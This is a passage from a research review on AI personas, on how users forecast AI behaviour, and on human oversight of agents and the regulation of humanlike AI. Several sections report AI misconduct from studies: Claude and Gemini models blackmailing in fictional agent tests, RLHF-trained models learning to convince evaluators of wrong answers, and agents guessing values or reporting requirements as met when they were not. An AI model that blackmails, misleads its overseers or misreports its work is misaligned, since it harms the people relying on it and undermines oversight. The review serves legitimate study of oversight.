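In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced a similar result in language models. They trained models first on documents that discussed the principles the models should follow, then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on the documents used earlier, so the examples alone did not determine how the models would behave elsewhere. A user who has seen an assistant behave well in familiar situations has much the same problem as the boss, because the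 same good behavior could come from different values.

A model can also acquire traits that don't belong to any obvious type of person. Developers often train one model on replies written by another, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two traits of a version of Google's Gemini largely to its teacher: confusion about dates, and blackmail in the same kind of fictional test that Anthropic used. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts and their replies from training did not remove the traits, but having a different teacher write the replies did.

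Engels and Nanda don't know what in the replies carried the traits. They list persona selection as one of seven possible reasons that removing examples works so poorly. Knowledge of people is little help here, because people wouldn't take a wrong date as a sign that someone might commit blackmail.

### Predicting one's own chatbot

The studies discussed so far tested models but did not measure users' forecasts. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people in the United States to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. Before talking to the chatbot, each person predicted where it would fall on eight scales from 0 to 10, each running between opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or honest and sycophantic. These people knew more about their chatbot than most users do, because they had written its persona.

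The researchers compared the ratings with measurements from inside the model, a small one called Llama-3.2-3B. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for empathy, the researchers had the model answer questions under instructions to be compassionate and then under instructions to be detached. They subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first, which gave a list of numbers, b. If a are the activations at the end of a user's system prompt, the empathy score is

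s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. The score is high when the prompt moves the model's activations in the direction of empathy. After further adjustment, the researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 was the highest value they had obtained from prompts designed to bring out the trait as strongly as possible.

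Counting the two traits in each pair separately gave 16 traits, of which 15 could be analyzed. Users' forecasts correlated with the scores for all 15, with a strong correlation of 0.683 for empathy. People who had written more empathetic prompts generally predicted more empathy. But the average forecast was significantly too high or too low for 11 of the 15. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less serious and less sycophantic.

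Forecasts can correlate strongly with actual scores and still be far off, because a correlation is unaffected by an error that is the same for every chatbot. If three chatbots score 2, 4 and 6 for empathy and their creators forecast 5, 7 and 9, the creators have ranked the chatbots correctly and the correlation is perfect, but every forecast is 3 points too high.

The figure of 11 out of 15 probably overstates users' errors. Each rating covered a pair of opposites, so someone who overestimated honesty would tend to underestimate sycophancy too, and one mistake could count as two. The comparison also assumes that a user's 8 out of 10 is equivalent to a particular score, and that score depends on the prompts the researchers used to set the top of the scale. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their rating scale may have exaggerated the errors. The correlations are less affected by this problem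 because they don't require the two scales to match.

A more serious problem is that the scores measured the model's internal activations rather than the chatbots' behavior. The researchers checked the scores using other system prompts, which a different AI model had written to ask for a trait at five levels of strength. The scores followed the requested level closely for some traits but only weakly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Nobody compared the scores with the replies that users' own chatbots gave. A user who forecast an honest chatbot might have been wrong about the score even if the chatbot was honest in conversation. The study therefore shows that users misjudged a measurement of the model's internal state, but how well they would have forecast its behavior remains unknown.

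About half of the participants saw the scores in a circular chart before chatting. Afterward they rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the group without the chart. This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because those who saw it were slightly more trusting to begin with, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

People who saw the chart revised their prompts no more often than the others, and the chart did not make them more confident that they could predict unintended behavior. They still rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. Everyone had made their forecasts before the chart appeared, so the study can't show whether it would have improved their accuracy. One participant's comment suggests that it might have. This participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the model gave them little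 priority, and then received false information from the chatbot.

### When a persona is informative

An assistant's persona best predicts how it will handle ordinary requests similar to those it was trained on. Training makes its behavior consistent on these requests, whether or not it has a stable character that extends beyond them. For example, an assistant that has patiently explained the last fifty error messages will very likely be patient about the next one.

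Experience with Claude 4 in chat can mislead users about its behavior in other settings. Kutasov and colleagues attribute its blackmail largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mainly used for chatting, but not for agents. Suppose a user had held 300 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 and none had gone wrong. If more than 1% of such conversations went wrong, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300, so the user could be fairly sure that the true rate was lower. But the user could not infer from this how often the same model would misbehave in the fictional agent tests, where the rate was 22%, even if its tone was the same in both settings.

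Emotional pressure can also make a persona less reliable. Marks and colleagues describe research in which emotional conversations moved a model's activations away from those typical of the Assistant, and its behavior became less like the Assistant's. Similarly, the warm-trained models made more mistakes when users were sad.

Some unusual requests remove an assistant's persona altogether. When researchers asked an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, it eventually began to produce text resembling its training data. Claude Opus 4.5 replied to a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets with many lines of code. It had apparently continued the message as part of a program, which a user could not have predicted from knowing Claude's character.

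Even with ordinary requests, a persona is a better guide to what an assistant will try to do than to whether it will succeed. A novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C may write a brilliant chemist who repeats the error. Similarly, a model can portray a careful mathematician and still state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered no, and then corrected itself. Users can't foresee such mistakes from the Assistant's careful manner. People also missed this kind of mistake when they forecast ChatGPT's math results.

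The Assistant's character may also not account for everything a system tries to do. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can portray both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer as Bob whenever the subject comes up. Neither character would be lying, but the system would still mislead its users. Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona selection model became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded the later stages of training. They think this could plausibly change as training continues to grow.

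## What does this mean for non-experts who oversee AI?

An overseer is a person responsible for checking, approving or stopping an AI system's actions. Many overseers have no training in AI, and some know little about the work they check. An office worker approves the steps of an agent that pays invoices. A caseworker reads a program's recommendation on a benefits claim and signs the decision, and a clinician does much the same with a program's reading of a scan. Developers pay raters to judge answers, then train models on the ratings. Parents and teachers decide whether a child may use an AI tutor, but often aren't in the room when it replies.

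Few non-experts can check everything their AI systems produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all the output of their Claude agents. Overseers therefore have to choose what to check, and to choose well they have to predict where the errors will be. For example, a parent has to predict what a child's AI tutor will say in conversations the parent will never read.

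### Choosing what to check

Suppose an AI system does 100 tasks, of which 50 look easy to people and 50 look hard. It fails on 20 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. The overseer has time to check 50 tasks and notices every failure in the work they check. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| What the overseer checks | Failures caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The 50 hard tasks | 10 |
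| 50 tasks chosen at random | 15 on average |
| The 50 easy tasks | 20 |

Checking the hard tasks works less well here than choosing tasks at random, though it would make sense with a new colleague. Participants who forecast ChatGPT's math results expected more failures on the questions that people find hard, so they might well have checked those first. That is the right choice if a system does fail more often on tasks that people find hard.

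An overseer who checks only the hard tasks will also struggle to notice the mistake. They see 10 failures in 50 tasks and may conclude that the system fails 20% of the time, when the true rate is 30% because it fails more often on the tasks they don't check.

Real overseers also miss failures in work they do check. For each kind of task,

failures caught = tasks checked × failure rate × share of failures noticed

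If the overseer notices 90% of the failures on easy tasks and 50% of those on hard ones, checking the easy tasks catches 50 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18 failures, while checking the hard tasks catches 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5. But if each failure on a hard task did four times as much harm as one on an easy task, those 5 would count as much as 20 failures on easy tasks, and checking the hard tasks would be slightly better.

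### Errors in finished work

People sometimes notice only a small share of failures. Most recent studies of people checking agents recruited programmers or employees of technology companies, who know more about AI than a typical overseer, and even they missed many errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer.

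In the second study, participants judged whether finished results were correct. They correctly identified wrong results 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays.

People who accepted wrong results often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. Another participant double-checked when the agent's path differed from their own. That is a good way to find a strange plan, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still guess a price. Similarly, readers of models' reasoning texts could follow the text but could not tell which sentences had affected later ones.

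The last study tested a display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record of the agent's actions, and compared it with a plainer one. With the new display, participants found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but they did not find more of them. Judging from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display. They were more confident in these mistakes with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6), although 11 mistakes per display are too few to measure the difference precisely. The researchers suspect that the cause was the green check marks beside the requirements. These were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a check mark when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

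In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the researchers planted a defect that made the available tests fail, and in the remaining two they planted a "silent" defect that the tests did not detect. They had told all participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

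Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and missed 43. For 34 of the missed defects, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. A manager might therefore learn more by asking overseers how carefully they checked than how sure they are.

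### Approving one action at a time

Some agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

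A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer will approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that uses an AI model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

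Testers refused about 17% of requests early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more. This is what would happen if people predicted from past behavior, because someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. The prediction is usually right, but it leads people to stop reading the requests. Summer Yue's weeks of success with a test inbox may have similarly reassured her about OpenClaw.

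Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Users seem to examine larger decisions more closely. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to perform single actions. Plans are usually written in plain language, so anyone who knows what they want can object to them, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge. Some rejected plans may have contained no error, since people also reject plans when they change their minds.

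Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be watching and stepping in instead of approving each step. This could make oversight better or worse, depending on whether they step in at the right moments.

### When approval shapes the answers

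Paid raters have a particular difficulty because their approval affects the answers they or other raters see later. If they approve a wrong answer because it is convincing, training on their ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) rewards that answer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people about 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, which trains models using human feedback, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programming problems. This can happen without the developers intending it. The size of the effect may have changed since 2024 because current models are different, but raters with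 only a few minutes per answer still have reason not to trust an answer because it seems convincing.

Experts also underestimate an agent's influence on them. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out what causes what from data) analyze a policy with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor, and the agent made an honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Afterward, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

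Both options were defensible, so these specialists were not wrong to agree. The result matters for oversight because people can't correct for an influence they haven't noticed. Non-experts have fewer arguments of their own to counter an agent's, so they would probably be easier to influence, though the experiment tested only specialists.

None of the studies in this section tested a humanlike cue on its own. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the display, Dissanayake and colleagues changed the defect, and Herdağdelen and colleagues changed the option that the agent favored. Anthropic compared people with an automated check. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, which can change tone along with much else. The experiments with Morgan, the warm chatbot, and the first-person "I'm not sure" did vary humanlike cues, but their participants assigned math problems or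 answered questions and did not supervise an agent. The claim that a humanlike persona makes oversight worse is therefore an inference, and most of the failures described here can be explained without it.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions or performs unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output.

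Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules would usually cover the caseworker with the benefits claim, but not the office worker whose agent pays invoices or a parent at home.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and benefits. The date for other high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already have EU safety rules, is August 2028. The regulation did not change the human oversight duties for Annex III systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the year's amendments were more cosmetic than real and mostly bought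 time.

The delay gives organizations time to work out how an overseer could show that they understand a system. An overseer's own claim to understand it is weak evidence. In the experiment with medical questions, people tended to think they understood when the system might be wrong, yet they mostly followed its wrong answers when it expressed no doubt. A training certificate is also weak evidence if the course never tests whether people can find the system's errors.

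An organization could test an overseer's understanding of a system with past cases whose outcomes it knows. The overseer would estimate the probability that the system got each case right, and the organization would calculate the Brier score of those estimates. If the overseer scores no better over enough cases than they would by giving the system's overall success rate every time, they haven't shown that they know where it fails, however well they can describe how it works.

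Someone whose sense of understanding is unreliable could therefore still meet the duty, as long as nobody relies on that sense. For example, a caseworker with no feel for a system's weaknesses may still know from a table that it gets four in ten claims from self-employed people wrong, and check every claim from that group. The duty has yet to take effect, so it isn't yet known whether courts will accept this as proper understanding.

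Awareness of automation bias is harder to show, because people can know about a bias in general and miss it in themselves. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. Real estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience relied on those prices as heavily as students did, but the agents largely denied it while the students admitted it.

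### Practice with feedback

Seeing their own mistakes seems to help people catch errors. In the coding study, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the other three. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51%) after it. Everyone got the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Participants may also have learned that this study contained hidden defects, which would help them less in a job where defects are rare.

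Their confidence changed much less, averaging 4.17 out of 5 before the feedback and 4.09 after it on tasks with silent defects. Although people got better at finding defects, their confidence was no more accurate a guide to whether they had found them.

A visible failure made people more alert only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one with failed tests, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

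Experience using AI doesn't seem to be enough to oversee it well. Participants who often used AI agents fixed no more silent defects than the others, just as frequent users of AI were no better at forecasting GPT-4o's choices. Everyday use rarely shows people the errors they missed. Skill at the work itself did help, which leaves non-expert overseers in the position of beginners. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

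Even skilled people can do worse with a system's help. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers. The six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

### Measured error rates and random audits

Assigning checks by measured error rates doesn't require overseers to have good intuitions. In the invented example, it doubles the failures caught from 10 to 20, although the overseer is no better at spotting them. But the organization first has to measure the rates. If it carefully audits 20 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and the true failure rates are 40% and 20%, it will find more failures among the easy tasks about nine times in ten.

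It should also measure how often overseers notice each kind of failure. In the coding study, people fixed from 8% to 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. Having non-experts do more checking on tasks where they catch few defects would accomplish little, so a specialist or an automated check should review that work. A model's own confidence could help direct the checks, since it separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers could. None of these studies tested assigning checks this way, so the case for it rests mainly on arithmetic. It also depends on up-to-date figures, because a new version of a model may fail in different places.

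Random audits can keep the figures current, because they include tasks that nobody expects to go wrong. If the overseer in the example checks 40 easy tasks and 10 randomly chosen hard ones, they will catch about 16 failures among the easy tasks and 2 among the hard ones. That is 18 failures instead of 20, but they may notice if the system gets worse at the hard tasks.

An organization can also audit its overseers by planting known errors. The closest example is Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, which showed that most testers would approve something clearly harmful. The 97% approval rate could not have shown this. But the test was meant to measure attention, not improve it. If alertness fades as fast as it seemed to in the coding study, an occasional planted error may not keep people careful for long.

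### Forecasts recorded in advance

Overseers can also write down their own answer to a problem before they see a system's output, so that they have something to compare it with. An earlier opinion is weak protection, however. When the specialists in causal inference had already taken a side on a decision, the agent's preference still raised their chance of switching by 53 percentage points. A written answer might be harder to abandon than a spoken or private one, and it would at least leave a record of the switch. That record would be useful because Herdağdelen and colleagues found that people's own accounts often left the agent out.

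Non-experts often can't solve a problem themselves, but they can still forecast whether an AI system will get it right. Before opening each invoice the system has reconciled, an office worker might write a forecast such as "80% likely to be right". The forecast has to come first because a long, fluent explanation can raise people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. After 100 invoices, if someone has established which were reconciled correctly, the worker can compare the forecasts with the results. They may find, for example, that the system was right on only 60% of the invoices they rated at 90%.

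Researchers have used forecasts of this kind to measure human projection, but those studies did not test whether recording forecasts makes people better overseers. Recording them would also take time that overseers may not have. One compromise would be to record forecasts only for the randomly audited tasks, where someone will establish the right answer anyway.

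## How should personas be designed so that users can predict them?

Developers can make an assistant easier to predict because they decide how it talks and much of what it does. They can remove humanlike cues, tie those cues to facts about the system, train the system to behave as its character suggests, or tell users where it behaves unlike a person. One product can combine several of these strategies.

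### Removing cues

The simplest change is to drop the name, the word "I" and the typing effect. If these cues make users judge the assistant by what they know about people, users should do this less with a plainer assistant. The most direct evidence is the small experiment in which fewer people gave every math problem to a "black box" than to "Morgan".

The gain there was about 0.2 right answers out of 20, whereas refusing to use the system at all lowered the score by 4.3. The gain would therefore vanish if the plainer presentation drove away roughly one user in twenty (0.2 / 4.3 ≈ 0.05). Companies have reason to worry about this, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that a more humanlike chatbot often increased engagement, though only in some groups of users.

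Removing surface features may also change users' impressions less than a developer expects. In the same research, surface features such as the name, emoji and response times alone made the chatbot seem 0.20 points more humanlike, a sociable style alone added 0.18, and the two together added 0.39. A developer who removed the surface features but kept the sociable style would therefore undo only about half of the increase.

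Even a chatbot without these additions seems human to many people. In the earlier ten-country study, the researchers told users they were talking to a chatbot and instructed the chatbot not to claim human characteristics. About 68% of users still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. Users most often mentioned the flow of the conversation, which a developer can't remove without making the chatbot worse at conversation.

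Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, argue that warnings won't solve this problem either. Language models now outdo many people at writing persuasively and empathetically and at inferring a person's traits from text, although the researchers think the models have no real empathy. They also think that telling users not to see human qualities in a system will work less and less well when the system displays those qualities. They ask whether developers should make such systems less humanlike or make use of the resemblance, which could help people understand complicated information, such as health information, but could also help someone deceive and manipulate people on a large scale.

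In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, an essay about the article, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) doubt that companies will voluntarily limit how humanlike their systems are. They propose a test that would rate this, so that companies could disclose the rating. But the rating would measure humanlike cues, so two assistants with the same rating could still differ greatly in how well users can predict what they will do. For example, both might say "I", but one might tell users when it can't do a task while the other promises a spreadsheet it isn't making.

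Some users would also lose something they value. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, lists experiments in which AI companions reduced loneliness in some settings, partly because people felt heard. A randomized evaluation of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found short-term improvements in symptoms. *Tool or Companion?* (2026) acknowledges such benefits but warns that designs with personality and warmth encourage people to treat a tool as a social partner, and that some become emotionally dependent on it. Feeling heard probably depends more on what a reply says than on the chatbot's name, so a developer might be able to drop the name with little loss to users, but removing the warmth would take more away from them.

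### Making cues informative

Developers can instead keep a humanlike cue and make it informative. When a careful colleague says "I'm not sure", that is a reason to check the answer. An assistant's doubt is as useful only if the developer ties it to a measurement. To do this, the developer tests the model on questions with known answers, records its confidence in each answer, and groups the answers by confidence. Each group gets a fixed phrase, and users learn how often answers with that phrase are correct.

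Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Phrase | Answers out of 1,000 | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" | 700 | 95% |
| "I think" | 200 | 70% |
| "I'm not sure" | 100 | 40% |

Overall, 84.5% of the answers are right. A user who gives every answer that probability has an expected Brier score of 0.845 × 0.155, or about 0.131. A user who knows what each phrase means scores

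0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.099

The phrases have made this user's judgments more accurate without changing the answers. The user is judging answers the system has already given, which is different from predicting them. But someone who can see which answers are doubtful has less need to predict, and may also notice that most of the doubtful ones are about the same subject.

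Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence. They also note that asking a model to state its confidence has proved less accurate than reading the probabilities it computes. A multiple-choice answer has one such probability, but a page of advice about a lease contains dozens of claims, and a developer would have to find a confidence level for each.

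OpenAI addresses doubt in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In the December 2025 version, the company ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This gives a model a reason to hedge when it is likely to be wrong, but the ranking doesn't settle how likely that has to be. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right one 0.7, a hedged wrong one −1 and a confident wrong one −3. If p is the chance of being right, confidence is better when

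p − 3(1 − p) > 0.7p − (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 0.87. If a confident wrong answer costs 9 points instead of 3, the threshold rises to about 0.96. Both sets of points fit OpenAI's ranking, so a user can't work out from the ranking what an answer without a hedge is worth.

A persona's friendly tone shouldn't affect the facts in its answers. Under the Model Spec, the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases an objective question, and the model may sympathize with a user's opinion but should not change its position just to agree. The warm-trained models that made more mistakes when users were sad would have failed this standard. Users can hardly detect such a failure, but a developer can test for it by automatically asking thousands of questions, each once plainly and once with a sad remark, and counting how often a right answer becomes a wrong one.

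Informative doubt may drive away customers, since it made people in the experiment with medical questions less willing to use the system again. It also doesn't alert users to the mistakes a model makes with high confidence. In the invented example, 35 of the 155 wrong answers come with "I'm sure". Once users have learned that the phrase is usually reliable, they will have less reason to check those 35 than before.

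### Making behavior fit the character

If users will treat an assistant as a certain kind of person, a developer can try to make it behave like that kind of person. An assistant that seems careful would check its work, and one that promises to report back would be able to do so. Users could then predict the assistant's behavior well from their ordinary judgments about people, without having to learn anything new.

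How well users can predict an assistant depends partly on its abilities. Suppose two possible updates would each remove ten failures per 100 tasks, one from tasks that people find easy and the other from tasks they find hard. Both would raise accuracy equally, but the first would also bring the system closer to users' forecasts, because users already expect it to succeed on easy tasks. A developer who wants a predictable assistant should therefore correct the mistakes that no competent person would make before adding to its most impressive abilities, unless the harder tasks matter much more.

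Anthropic describes Claude's character in Claude's constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company says it wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing or observing it. Claude may take on another tone or persona when a business or user asks, but its underlying values should stay the same, as an actor's do.

These are promises about values, and they leave much behavior unspecified. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules would make Claude more predictable and violations easier to spot, but it still relies mostly on judgment, with a short list of absolute prohibitions, because rules can't anticipate every situation. A user who knows that Claude is honest and considerate can predict that it won't knowingly lie about a medical test. They can't predict as easily whether it will mention getting a second opinion, because considerate people differ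 about that.

OpenAI's Model Spec has more explicit rules, including an order of authority for settling conflicts between instructions. This helps a reader predict what a model should do if, say, a user asks a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's restrictions. But the reader also needs to know the shop's instructions, which users normally don't see.

Both companies also say that their models don't fully match the documents. A promise about character therefore describes the developer's aim, and only tests can show how close the model comes to it. Those tests should include running the model under different names, since Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved more under another name in one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios.

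Users don't all infer the same character from an assistant, just as one observer of a robot may see fear where another sees politeness. A developer can make the assistant fit the character that most users infer, but some users will still infer the wrong one.

A good fit between persona and behavior could also make rare departures more dangerous. Suppose an agent acts out of character in 500 of 10,000 tasks, and its wary users check 90% of its work. They miss about 50 departures. An improved version departs only 100 times, but because it nearly always behaves as expected, users check only 5% of its work. They now miss about 95 departures, even though the agent departs a fifth as often.

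These figures are invented, and better reliability usually helps if people keep checking. But people seem to check less after a long run of good behavior, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of permission requests. To limit this effect, a developer could require approval for the few actions that do the most damage, whatever the agent's record. It could also report departures found in testing, so that users know they happen before encountering one.

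### Helping users forecast

Such reports are part of a different approach, which gives users information about the system itself so they don't have to reason from what they know about people. A developer can publish the kinds of task a system fails at, let users preview its behavior, or warn them when it is about to do something they wouldn't expect from a person.

Published failure patterns should help most when they are simple, as in the diagram experiment. A notice such as "This assistant often miscounts objects in pictures" is easy to apply. But Gemma's mistake about a piece of code depended on two misleading names. A list of every such mistake would be too long to read and out of date after the next update.

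Previews have a similar problem. Karny and colleagues computed their chart of a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, before the chatbot had written any replies, so the chart could update quickly while a user edited the prompt. But they point out that the same prompt can produce different behavior in different versions of a model, so the preview has to change with the model. Their method also requires access to the numbers inside the model, which users of most commercial assistants don't have.

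A preview could instead show what the chatbot does in a few revealing cases. Someone designing an emotional support chatbot might see its answer to a user who is upset and mistaken about a fact. This would be slower, since the model has to write the answers, but the designer wouldn't have to interpret a sycophancy score.

Warnings can appear when a user needs them. If ChatGPT had displayed "Work stops when this message ends" above its estimate of two to three hours, the TechRadar editor would probably not have waited until the next day. This warning is easy to get right because the limit is always the same. Warnings about unusual mistakes are harder to get right. Suppose an agent behaves unexpectedly in 20 of 1,000 tasks, and a detector catches 15 of these but also flags 10% of the other 980. Users will see 113 warnings, of which 98 are false, and will soon start dismissing the warnings,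 as people do with permission requests.

It is also unclear how many users would consult any of this. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a 2026 review of chatbots that encourage exercise, suggests that people find it easier and more reassuring to explain a system's behavior in human terms than as abstract computation. If so, users may rely on an impression they form without effort instead of a table of error rates. A persona could help by mentioning its limits in its usual conversational voice, which would otherwise lead people to forget them.

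### What the law requires

China, California and the European Union all have rules in force for humanlike or conversational AI.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What they mainly require |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on humanlike interaction services | In force since July 15, 2026 | Disclosure, limits on emotional dependence and manipulation, protection of minors |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026, with annual reports from July 1, 2027 | Disclosure, a protocol on suicide and self-harm, protection of minors |
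| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | In force since August 2, 2026 | Disclosure |

China's measures cover services that imitate a person's character, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. Providers may not cater to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent, or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Fines go up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health.

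Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them with a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of excessive dependence. The law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also includes a reminder about time for anyone who uses a service continuously for more than two hours.

Some provisions come close to addressing predictability. Providers must promptly find and correct systematic errors, notify users before ending a service, and carry out a new safety assessment when new technology substantially changes the service. This assessment could matter a great deal to a user whose companion's character suddenly changes. But providers submit it to the authorities, and its required topics, which range from training data to complaint handling, don't include whether users can predict what the service will do.

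The California law *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. They must always tell users they know are minors, and by default remind them at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

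This law does make chatbots more predictable in one narrow respect. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm and publish its details on their websites, so parents can find out in advance what a chatbot is supposed to do if a child mentions suicide. In September 2026, California added another law, SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that SB 1119 will require time limits for minors, safety plans, and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

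Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act is broader than the other rules because it isn't limited to companions. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Act makes an exception when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the European Commission wants regulators and companies to interpret the exception narrowly. The Commission approved the content of detailed guidelines in July 2026. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines will apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. The duty itself could take effect before then.

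Disclosing that a system is an AI can stop users from mistaking it for a person, but most of the forecasting errors in this field have another cause. The people who predicted ChatGPT's math results and the editor who waited for his spreadsheet all knew that they were dealing with an AI system, but they could not infer from this which questions it would get wrong or whether it could work between messages.

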